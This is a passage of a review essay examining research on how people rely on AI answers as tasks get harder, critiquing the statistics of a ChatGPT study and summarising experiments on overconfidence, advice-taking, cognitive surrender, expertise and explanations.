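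The descriptions of the trends conflict too. Hümmer and colleagues argue that the gaps were nearly identical in the second and third waves, which they take as a sign that the gaps are a lasting feature of working with AI, but they also say that the gaps progressively widened. The belief-performance gap grew by 11 points between those waves on the production plan, and went from −3 to +13 on the triangle. They call the gap on the two draws "escalating", although it shrank from 27.9 points to 23.9 and then 21.5.

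None of this suggests the data are worthless. Most of the errors look like they came from copying numbers between drafts. But with so few participants, a reader has to check the counts before using any summary figures.

### Whose confidence the gaps describe

Both papers state that only people who had asked ChatGPT about a problem were asked whether the solution was correct and whether they could prove it, but the percentages don't fit this. In the third wave, one person out of 22 had asked ChatGPT about the percentage problem, so the share who could prove the solution should be 0% or 100%, but it is reported as 90.9%. In the first wave, nobody had asked about that problem, yet the table gives 80.0% as the share who thought the solution was correct.

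The same check works for the production plan. In the third wave, 93.8% thought the solution was correct. With at most 23 people answering, the only count that gives 93.8% is 15 out of 16, but only 14 people had asked ChatGPT. In the first wave the figure was 63.6%, which has to be 7 out of 11, but only 7 people had asked ChatGPT. So some people in these groups must have judged answers they reached without ChatGPT.

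The belief-performance gap can't be a clean measure of trust in AI answers if it includes people who didn't use AI. The growth of the gap on the production plan is also based on very few people. In the first wave, 4 of 11 didn't think the solution was correct, compared with 1 of 16 in the third.

The proof-belief gap has a similar fault. In the first wave, more people said they could prove the triangle and production solutions than said they thought them correct. Anyone who says they can prove an answer should also think it correct, so different people probably answered the two questions. The arithmetic confirms this for the production plan, because no whole number out of 11 gives 66.7% and none out of 16 gives 80.0%. Part of each gap may just be a difference between the two groups.

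A yes-or-no question also can't measure calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, because it doesn't record how confident they are. Suppose ten people are each 60% sure of their answer, and six of them are right. They are perfectly calibrated, but if asked whether they think their answer is correct, all ten can honestly say yes, which gives a belief-performance gap of +40 points. On an easy problem, where ten people are each 95% sure, the same honest answers give a gap of only about 5 points. So the gap can grow with difficulty even among people who judge their own chances perfectly. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap on the production plan, since fewer than half of the answers were right, but it could explain a good part of it.

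### Overconfidence was there before AI

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be more overconfident on harder questions, which they call the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* (1977), using questions with two possible answers. In one experiment, people looked at children's drawings, judged whether each came from Europe or Asia, and said how likely they were to be right. They were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 68%. On easier questions the overconfidence shrank, and when people got more than about 80% right, they tended to be underconfident.

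One would therefore expect people working with pencil and paper to show a belief-performance gap that widens on harder problems. The third-wave figures fit this closely. The share of people who thought the solution was correct hardly changed across the four problems (100%, 93.8%, 88.2% and 93.8%), while accuracy halved. The table compares the gaps, calculated from the counts of correct answers, with those that would result if 94% of people, the average of the four figures, had believed the solution on every problem.

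| Problem | Share correct | Gap from the counts | Gap if 94% always believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 95.2% | +4.8 | −1.2 |
| Right triangle | 81.0% | +12.8 | +13.0 |
| Two draws | 66.7% | +21.5 | +27.3 |
| Production plan | 47.8% | +46.0 | +46.2 |

Nearly all of the growth in the gap comes from the fall in accuracy. That is still a real failing, because people should become less sure as problems get harder. But this can happen without AI, and the study had no group who worked without ChatGPT, so there's no way to tell whether ChatGPT made it worse.

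Researchers disagree about how much of the hard-easy effect is psychological. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson argued in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000) that much of it is a statistical artefact. One reason is that researchers use the share of people who get a question right both to judge how hard it is and to calculate overconfidence, which is average confidence minus that share. If bad luck lowers the share, the question looks harder and people look more overconfident, even if their judgment hasn't changed.

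Another reason is that confidence can't exceed 100%, so on a question that everyone gets right, any error in people's confidence ratings can only make them look underconfident. On the percentage problem at the German campus, where 95.2% of answers were correct, the belief-performance gap could have been at most 4.8 points, compared with 52.2 on the production plan.

When Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies that used two-option general-knowledge questions and corrected for these two problems, the hard-easy effect nearly disappeared. They also found more overconfidence on questions that researchers had picked by hand than on questions sampled at random from a subject, and difficulty alone didn't account for the difference. Hand-picked questions are more likely to include ones where a usually sensible hunch leads to the wrong answer. The production problem looks like one of these, because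 making some of both products is often a good plan in real factories but costs money here.

Their argument means that a gap that widens across four hand-picked problems is weak evidence of a bias, and even weaker evidence that AI causes one. The argument concerns general-knowledge questions, not optimisation problems, and it doesn't show that people are well calibrated on every kind of hard task.

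### A hypothesis worth testing

Hümmer and colleagues concede much of this, mostly in the later parts of the paper. They accept that they can't show that AI caused the gaps, and they say that four problems may be too few to track ability reliably. They also warn that their participants, who were mostly well educated and used to AI, may not resemble people in workplaces where mistakes have serious consequences.

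One result holds up reasonably well. In the third wave, 15 of 16 people thought the solution to the production problem was correct, but only 11 of the 23 submitted plans were. The 95% intervals for these shares, 72% to 99% and 29% to 67%, don't overlap. People who doubted their answer may have skipped the question about it, so the real gap could be smaller than 46 points. But even if all seven who didn't answer had submitted wrong plans, 15 of the 16 who answered would have thought the solution was correct and only 11 would have submitted a correct one, a gap of 25 points. Assuming that people submitted the solution they were asked about, at least four believed a wrong one.

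The study's figures show that some people used ChatGPT on a hard problem and that some people were sure of wrong answers to it. The two groups may overlap, but the figures don't show by how much. The study's most useful contribution is the hypothesis that a finished solution from an AI makes people surer of a wrong answer than they would be of one they had worked out themselves. The randomised trials that Hümmer and colleagues call for could test this if some people solved the problem alone, others judged a solution from ChatGPT, and everyone gave their confidence as a percentage.

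## Whether people rely on AI more as tasks get harder

Relying on an AI for a task means deciding to ask it and then deciding to use its answer. The three-wave study recorded only whether people asked. As tasks get harder, people could ask more often but use a smaller share of the answers. For example, they might ask an AI about 40% of their easy tasks and use 90% of the answers, but ask about 60% of their hard tasks and use only 60% of the answers. They would then use AI answers for 36% of the tasks in each group.

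### Which tasks people take to an AI

People use AI more for harder tasks, even when none of the tasks is very hard. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave each participant four tasks that each take less than five minutes without help, and let them choose whether to use a chatbot. The tasks came in easier and harder versions, such as naming one Olympic medalist or five. Participants used the chatbot on 38% of the easier versions and 57% of the harder ones.

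A separate group, asked only which tasks they would prefer to do with AI, picked 20% of the easier versions and 46% of the harder ones. That is a rise of 26 percentage points, compared with 19 in actual use, because people use AI on easy tasks much more than they expect to. For example, hardly anyone wanted help with adding 27 and 56, but at least a fifth of the people who had the chatbot available used it for that. Surveys that ask people when they use AI may therefore overstate how much difficulty affects their use.

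Habit affected how often people used AI nearly as much as difficulty did. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues made some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then gave everyone easy tasks and let them choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone.

Usage records also show people bringing demanding work to AI. For the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, analysed a million conversations from November 2025. The work tasks in them tended to require more education than tasks in the economy as a whole. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the share of chatbot conversations in which people chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that a task's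 usual occupation pays. Pay is only a rough guide to difficulty, and Anthropic can't see the tasks its users chose to do alone.

### Advice on counting crowds

The second decision is easier to study if everyone gets advice, whether or not they ask for it. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, did this in three experiments with about 1,500 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the number of people in each of ten photographs, which showed from 15 people in the easiest to 5,000 in the hardest. Each easy photograph was an enlarged quarter of a hard one, so the two kinds differed mainly in crowd size.

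After each guess, participants saw a number and could change their answer. The number supposedly came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In fact, only the label differed. Bogert and colleagues measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

Someone who guesses 200, sees advice of 400 and changes their answer to 300 has a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1.

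People followed both kinds of advice more on the hard photographs, and the increase was larger for the algorithm's advice. The last column shows the difference between the two increases.

| Experiment | Design | Extra increase for the algorithm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each person saw advice from one source, always correct | 0.036 (0.004 to 0.068) |
| 2 | Each person saw advice from both sources, always correct | 0.038 (0.002 to 0.074) |
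| 3 | Half of the advice was correct and half was double the true number | 0.037 (0.004 to 0.071) |

These effects are small, and each interval comes close to zero, but three nearly identical estimates are unlikely to be due to chance. The result held after adjusting for how accurate and confident people's first guesses were and, from the second experiment on, how good they were with numbers. People who guessed well on their own didn't favor the algorithm any more or less than people who guessed badly.

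Most of the increase came from people relying more on any advice when they were unsure, whether the source was an algorithm or other people. In the first experiment, people gave the crowd's average 0.132 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones. They gave the algorithm's advice 0.168 more weight (0.132 + 0.036), so the increase for the crowd was nearly four fifths as large.

This reliance was sensible in the first two experiments, because the advice was always right. The third experiment is more worrying. On easy photographs, people gave the algorithm's correct numbers about 0.15 more weight than its doubled ones. On hard photographs, this preference for good advice appears to vanish, because the regression term for the change is −0.146, which cancels it almost exactly. Bogert and colleagues don't state this result, and it depends on their having coded that term in the same way as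 the others. But it is easy to believe, because it is much easier to see that a photograph of 15 people doesn't contain 30 than to tell 5,000 people from 10,000.

Bogert and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with different results. In Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), difficulty didn't affect how much people favored algorithms, and in Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), people relied on algorithms less as tasks got harder. They point out that their own experiments varied difficulty more strongly and paid people for accuracy. Even so, a bare number from an unseen algorithm is very different from a page of fluent working from a chatbot, so a result about counting crowds may not apply to chatbots.

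### After people see the AI fail

As people use a tool, they see it make mistakes and could learn to rely on it less for the kinds of task it gets wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how 577 US adults react to errors on easy and hard tasks. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a complication such as a fork. The researchers planted errors in one, three or five of the diagrams, choosing either the simplest or the most complex.

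Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one from a prompt they would write. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. For each diagram, a computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid what the chance is worth to you. Someone who doesn't mind risk and thinks the tool has a 60% chance of succeeding should bid 30 cents.

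The average bid fell as the number of errors rose, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could well be due to chance (p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more, because they are more surprising. The gap was no wider when people saw several errors instead of one.

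Two other results hint at an effect. In a questionnaire, people's expectations of AI depended on which diagrams it had failed on. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams. Anthis and colleagues found this second result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test.

People may have responded to the pattern of errors despite the null result, because the comparisons that Anthis and colleagues report average the bids over simple and complex diagrams. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on complex diagrams might bid high for simple ones and low for complex ones, while someone who noticed that it failed only on simple diagrams might do the opposite, and their average bids could be the same. Testing whether people rely on a tool less where they have seen it fail would require comparing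 the bids for each kind of diagram separately.

The bids were also surprisingly low and varied little with the tool's success rate. A tool that succeeds nine times out of ten is worth 45 cents per use, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25, so the average bid should have fallen by 20 cents between the group that saw one error and the group that saw five. It fell by only 6 cents. People who had watched nine successes out of ten bid as if the tool would work 54% of the time. They may have doubted their own prompts or disliked the gamble, but they don't seem to have trusted AI too readily. Because they bid before seeing any output, the experiment measures their willingness to use the tool rather than to accept what it produces.

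### How much people hand over in real use

Anthropic's January report comes closer to the second decision, because it estimates how much of the decision-making users left to the AI. Claude itself read the conversations and rated this autonomy from 1 to 5. It also estimated how long each task would take a person, whether the user could have done it alone, and whether the conversation had succeeded. The report compares two common kinds of request:

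| Claude's estimate | Personal life management | Software development |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a person working alone | 1.8 hours | 3.3 hours |
| User could have done it alone | 96% | 82% |
| Task succeeded | 78% | 61% |
| Autonomy given to the AI | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |

Users gave Claude about as much autonomy on the software tasks as on the personal ones, although it failed at the software tasks more often. Across all chatbot conversations, users gave Claude slightly more autonomy on more complex tasks, while its success rate fell from 70% on tasks below high-school level to 66% on college-level ones. How often users handed over a task instead of working on it with Claude was almost unrelated to the level of education the task required.

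People brought harder tasks to Claude and didn't become much more guarded with them, which is weaker than the premise that they rely on AI more as tasks get harder. Giving Claude autonomy also doesn't mean accepting its work unchecked, since a programmer can let Claude make every decision and then test the code before using it. Claude's ratings of its own success will also miss errors it can't recognise. Anthropic adds that users choose which tasks to bring, so if they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at, the success rate on hard tasks will look better than it would on a random selection.

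Two results in the March report point the other way. People who had used Claude for at least six months brought it tasks requiring more education than newer users did, but were less likely to hand over a whole task and more likely to work through it in several rounds. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about 3 to 5 percentage points depending on what the comparison held constant. They may have learned this from experience, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before six months. The other result is that between November and February the average task became slightly simpler, yet users gave Claude more autonomy.

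Anthropic has since replaced the models behind these figures, and it changed some of its methods for the June edition (Anthropic, 2026). The success rates are therefore out of date, though the tasks people choose to give AI may change more slowly.

### When people hold back

Some tasks seem hard enough to deter people from asking AI for help, as complex problems did in the three-wave study. The same may be true of some writing tasks. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) cites an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which the amount of AI-generated content fell as the tasks moved toward higher-order thinking, such as analysis and synthesis. But less AI text doesn't necessarily mean less reliance, because a student can take an argument from a chatbot and put it entirely in their own words.

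The kind of task may matter as much as its difficulty. Counting a crowd has a correct answer that an algorithm could plausibly compute. Bogert and colleagues suspect that people would be less comfortable leaving a negotiation or a matter of taste to an algorithm, no matter how hard they found the task.

These findings needn't contradict those in which reliance rises. People seem to ask AI for help when a task is hard for them, unless they think it is also hard for the AI. If so, reliance would rise with difficulty as long as people expect the AI to succeed, then level off or fall. An experiment that covers only part of that range could show a rise, a fall or no change. This explanation is a guess, because none of these studies tests the whole range.

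Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Novices have little expertise of their own to use when a task gets hard, so these experiments may find a steeper rise in reliance on AI than experiments with specialists would.

### When it makes sense to rely on AI more

Relying on AI more for harder tasks can be right, even though AI makes more mistakes on them, because the right amount of reliance depends on how much better the AI is than the person.

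Suppose an accounts assistant has 100 simple invoice sums and 100 hard questions about foreign tax. Working alone, the assistant would get 97 of the sums and 30 of the tax questions right. An AI would get 95 of the sums and 60 of the tax questions right. The table shows the results if the assistant accepts the AI's answers without checking them.

| Where the assistant uses AI | Sums right | Tax questions right | Total right | AI errors accepted |
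|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 97 | 30 | 127 | 0 |
| Sums only | 95 | 30 | 125 | 5 |
| Tax questions only | 97 | 60 | 157 | 40 |
| Everywhere | 95 | 60 | 155 | 45 |

The best of the four policies is to use the AI only for the tax questions, although the assistant then accepts eight times as many errors as when using it only for the sums. The AI's accuracy drops by 35 points from the sums to the tax questions, but the assistant's own accuracy drops by 67 points. Using the AI only for the sums is the worst policy, but someone who looked only at the AI's accuracy would choose it, because the AI is right on 95% of the sums.

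A tax specialist who would get 80 of the hard questions right alone would get 20 fewer right by accepting the same AI answers. Accepting them is a mistake for the specialist but a good decision for the assistant, and a study can tell these cases apart only by measuring how well each person does without AI.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) builds a computer simulation around this comparison. Simulated people choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check it, based on the score they expect from each option minus the effort. On the hardest tasks, overreliance reached 0.38 with a poor AI and 0.16 with a good one, on a scale that counts a half-right answer as half an error. These results aren't evidence about real people, because Biswas wrote the equations so that harder tasks cause more mistakes by both the AI and the person and make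 checking take more effort. But the model does show that even perfect judgment leaves some overreliance. If an AI is right 80% of the time, half right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting its answers is the best option available, a person who always accepts them still has an overreliance score of 0.15.

The accounts example also assumes that the assistant has to answer every question. If they can leave a question open or pass it to the specialist, an AI that is more accurate than they are may still not be accurate enough to rely on. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, an open question 0, and a wrong answer −L. Accepting the AI's tax answers is then worth 0.6 − 0.4L on average, which is negative if L is more than 1.5. A mistake about foreign tax could easily be that harmful.

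To make any of these choices well, people need a fair idea of how much the AI will help, and they can misjudge this even on simple tasks. In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, people predicted that using AI would save them 56 seconds per task on average, but it saved about 8. They were nearly right about how long they would take alone, but they expected to take 43 seconds with AI and took 86.

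## Whether people can tell wrong AI answers from right ones

The second premise of the four-step argument is that people get worse at telling right AI answers from wrong ones as tasks get harder. A researcher could test this directly by showing people right and wrong answers at several levels of difficulty and recording how often they accept each kind. If the premise is true, the gap between the two rates should shrink as difficulty rises. Most experiments do just part of this. Some analyse only wrong answers, and others keep the difficulty roughly constant.

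### Explanations on easy and hard decisions

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, varied the difficulty of the task. They had 200 people read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple text classifier's guess appeared above each biography. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for or against the guess.

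The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they classified the same biographies without AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

where a is the share of people who chose the most popular of the five answers. If everyone agrees, the difficulty is 0. If the answers are spread evenly, each gets 20% and the difficulty is 1. The 14 biographies that mattered for the analysis, all of which the classifier got wrong, ranged from 0.10 to 0.66. The formula ignores whether the popular answer is correct, so a biography that fools everybody counts as easy.

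People accepted the AI's wrong guesses far more often on harder biographies. The highlights made people less likely to accept a wrong guess on easy biographies, but this benefit shrank as difficulty rose and disappeared on the hardest ones. This decline was statistically significant for how often people agreed with a wrong guess (p = 0.039) but not for how often they chose the right profession (p = 0.118). On the hardest biographies, people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong guesses than people without them, but this reversal is only a trend.

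Judging whether an AI's reason is strong enough takes mostly the same knowledge as answering the question yourself, because you have to know how much that reason should count. Suppose a biography mentions patients, a hospital and lectures, and the classifier guesses "professor", with "lectures" highlighted. A reader who has already recognised a surgeon can see that the classifier gave that word too much weight, but a reader torn between surgeon and professor sees a good reason to choose professor.

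Some explanations avoid this problem because people can check them without knowing the answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the mazes were harder. People can trace a given route through a maze even if it would have taken them a long time to find. Similarly, the argument about swapping B for A in the factory problem can convince someone who would never have thought of it.

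The experiment measures overreliance but not whether people can tell wrong guesses from right ones, because the analysis leaves out the biographies that the classifier got right. People may have accepted more right guesses as well as more wrong ones as the decisions got harder. Some of the rise in wrong answers would also have happened without AI, because when a biography divides opinion, more people pick the classifier's wrong answer before they have seen it. Seeing the guess still increased the share of people who picked the wrong answer at every level of difficulty.

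### Cognitive surrender

Much of the recent worry about unnoticed errors comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). It describes three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, using seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. The pen costs 10 cents, but most people think of 20.

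Participants could open a chat window beside each question and ask GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People who could use it got 71.0% right when it was correct, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% right when it was wrong, a loss of 14 (the abstract gives 15). Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

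When people in this experiment opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong, they accepted its answer 79.8% of the time, which is widely quoted as 80%. They opened the chat on 52.8% of the trials where the chatbot was wrong, so they accepted a wrong answer on about 42% of those trials. Across all three experiments, people accepted 73% of wrong answers after opening the chat.

Many of the people who accepted a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. More than half of the answers people gave alone were incorrect, and the questions are meant to draw out the same mistake the chatbot made. If the chatbot had no effect on people who left it closed, the whole 14-point drop in accuracy came from the 53% of trials where people opened it, a drop of about 27 points on those trials. So for every 100 wrong chatbot answers people looked at, they accepted about 80 but gave only about 27 fewer right answers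 than they would have alone.

The word "surrender" also describes a state of mind that the experiments didn't observe. Shaw and Nave count every accepted wrong answer as surrender, even when the person worked through the notebook problem and got 20 cents.

Their data do contain a good measure of discrimination, from the trials on which people opened the chat:

| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap in points |
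|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

In the first four rows, people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The negative gap under time pressure may be due to chance.

The time limit lowered the accuracy of people answering without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People under the time limit still did much better with a correct chatbot than people with unlimited time did without one.

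In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others. They also did better on a question without the chatbot (64% against 42%), so they were probably solving more of the problems themselves, which gave them an answer to compare with the chatbot's.

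That experiment can't separate the effects of money and feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied only feedback. Students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a reliable assistant more than a misleading one. Without that feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

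Even with feedback, people can be slow to adjust. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of students on a fifth question they were unsure about. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an older chess experiment in which an AI adviser's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 trials. Over the next five trials, the share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21%, about what people would have scored by copying the adviser. It recovered to only 33% over the five trials after that.

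### Errors that models make by themselves

Shaw and Nave chose the chatbot's mistakes, picking the most tempting wrong answer for each question. A model's own mistakes may be easier to spot, such as a total that makes no sense, or harder, such as a wrong sign on the second page of a derivation. Their chatbot was also wrong half the time. People who are used to a chatbot that rarely fails on short puzzles have good reason to accept its answers.

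*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested people with questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The AI model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always gets these questions wrong, even without instructions to mislead. In one experiment with 812 people, those without AI got 28% of the questions right, declined to answer 17%, and reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100. Those who could ask the AI got 10% right, declined to answer 1%, and reported an average confidence of 75.9.

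When people earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, the AI group got 17% right but was hardly more willing to decline to answer. This suggests money alone helps only a little. Still, someone who doesn't remember the film has nothing to check the answer against. The experiment also can't show whether people would have trusted a right answer more, because the AI was almost never right. Newer models got many of the same questions right.

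Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, come closer to testing whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Each person judged four correct and four incorrect answers, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. People who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Their judgments were correct 53.8% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

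Other groups also saw some kind of explanation. Palod and colleagues found that people shown a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working toward an answer, accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. Adding the trace made people accept more right answers but did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. People shown arguments for and against the answer accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. The gap was 21 points in both groups, and both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. These figures don't support the paper's conclusions that a trace persuades people without informing them and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

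Each group made only about 100 judgments of each kind of answer, so the differences between groups could be due to chance. But people who saw a trace seem to have had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on problems that few of them could solve.

### How far expertise protects people

Two other datasets in Liu's reanalysis allow a comparison of professionals with non-experts, although the two groups did different tasks. In one, 244 non-experts made judgments about art. In the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged dermatology cases. Everyone made 24 judgments, and after each one they saw AI advice and could change their answer. Five of the 24 pieces of advice were wrong.

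Wrong AI advice lowered non-experts' accuracy in art from 51% to 34% and dermatologists' accuracy in dermatology from 51% to 44%. The dermatologists' accuracy fell less, so their training seems to have protected them. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned it 15% of the time, compared with 33% for the non-experts. But they made little use of good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts.

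Neither group was more likely to change its answers after good advice than after bad. The dermatologists changed their answers less often, so they were more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. The same trade-off appeared between individuals in the art study, where people who scored higher on the five judgments with wrong advice tended to score lower on the 19 with right advice.

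*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found something similar among teachers. The researchers asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 labelled each example as effective or not, and the researchers set its accuracy to 80%. The table compares people's answers with the AI's labels, including on examples where they couldn't see the label.

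| | Tutors, label hidden | Tutors, label shown | Others, label hidden | Others, label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 74.9% | 79.4% | 77.7% | 86.6% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Gap in points | 23.3 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 11.1 |
| Correct overall | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |

The tutors followed the AI less than the other group did, whether it was right or wrong. With the label shown, their gap was only slightly larger than the other group's. Because the AI was usually right, following it less gave them a slightly lower overall score. Seeing the label also narrowed the gap in both groups, since it moved people toward the AI's wrong answers more than toward its right ones, partly because they already agreed with most of the right ones.

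The scores with hidden labels show that the tutors weren't better at this task, so the study is more informative about professional experience than about skill. In the five cases where the AI was wrong, the dermatologists did no better than someone guessing between two options would. In both studies, people with professional experience may have lacked the knowledge needed to spot the particular errors they were shown.

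Experts can catch mistakes in long answers about their own subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists reviewed AI answers to scholarly questions, and all ten pointed out some kind of incorrect answer without being asked to look for one. Some of the flawed answers had the main concepts right but the values or terminology wrong, which a newcomer would struggle to notice. The study lists the errors the experts found, so it can't tell us how many they missed.

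### Fluent answers and confident readers

A person who can't check an answer may judge it by how it reads. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. They also reported that the work overwhelmed them, which could be one reason they used these cues. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of AI answers, especially when the explanations are longer.

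Explanations also make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, even when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With an explanation and no sources, they answered correctly 78% and 17% of the time, respectively. They were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. One participant complained that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete", so some people seem to treat the presence of reasoning as evidence that an answer is right.

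A conversation can raise confidence even more. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the last question was always one that the student had been unsure about. Students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after about a minute of discussion with GPT-4.5, but their accuracy was 51% before and 47% after. In a later experiment, conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of which option was correct. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion.

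People's confidence is still some guide to accuracy when they use AI. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were slightly more confident when the chatbot was available (82% against 78%), and equally confident whether it was right or wrong. Yet their odds of being correct were 22% higher for each extra 10 points of confidence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answering medical questions with AI were more confident in both the model's response and their own final answer when the model was right than when it was wrong. This was true whether or not they saw information about the model's uncertainty.

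*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on expert-level biology tasks. Both groups were overconfident. When people said they were 100% sure, those with AI scored about 45% on average and those without scored about 35%. As in the other experiments, AI made people more confident, but here it also raised their accuracy enough to make their confidence a better guide than the other group's. So the effect of AI on calibration depends partly on how good its answers are. An experiment that supplies mostly wrong answers will almost inevitably find that AI makes people overconfident.

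### Tests that vary difficulty

The exam study by Palod and colleagues tests the premise most directly, because people rated how well they knew each problem before they judged the AI's answer. The table shows how often their judgments were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| What the person said about the problem | Answer only | Reasoning trace | Summary of trace | Argument for the answer | Arguments for and against |
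|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Couldn't solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

When people saw only the AI's answer, those who knew the problem could usually tell whether it was right, and everyone else was guessing, as the premise predicts. But people who claimed to know the answer also had to write it down before they saw the AI's, which may itself have helped them. Some groups are also tiny. The 61.5% figure, for example, could come from as few as 13 judgments.

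In the columns with explanations, the explanations seem to have helped people who didn't know the answer but not people who did, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found with highlighted words. This may be because a highlight shows which words influenced a classifier, while a worked solution contains steps that a school graduate might be able to check even if they couldn't have found them. But the numbers are small, so the reversal may not be real.

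Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked at students' confidence. When students were unsure of their first answer, the assistant persuaded them of false answers about as often as true ones (82% for false and 76% for true in the first experiment, a difference that could be due to chance). Across the four experiments, it was more persuasive with true answers only when students had been very confident in their first answer. However, confidence isn't the same as knowledge, and the researchers deliberately picked some questions on which students were confidently wrong.

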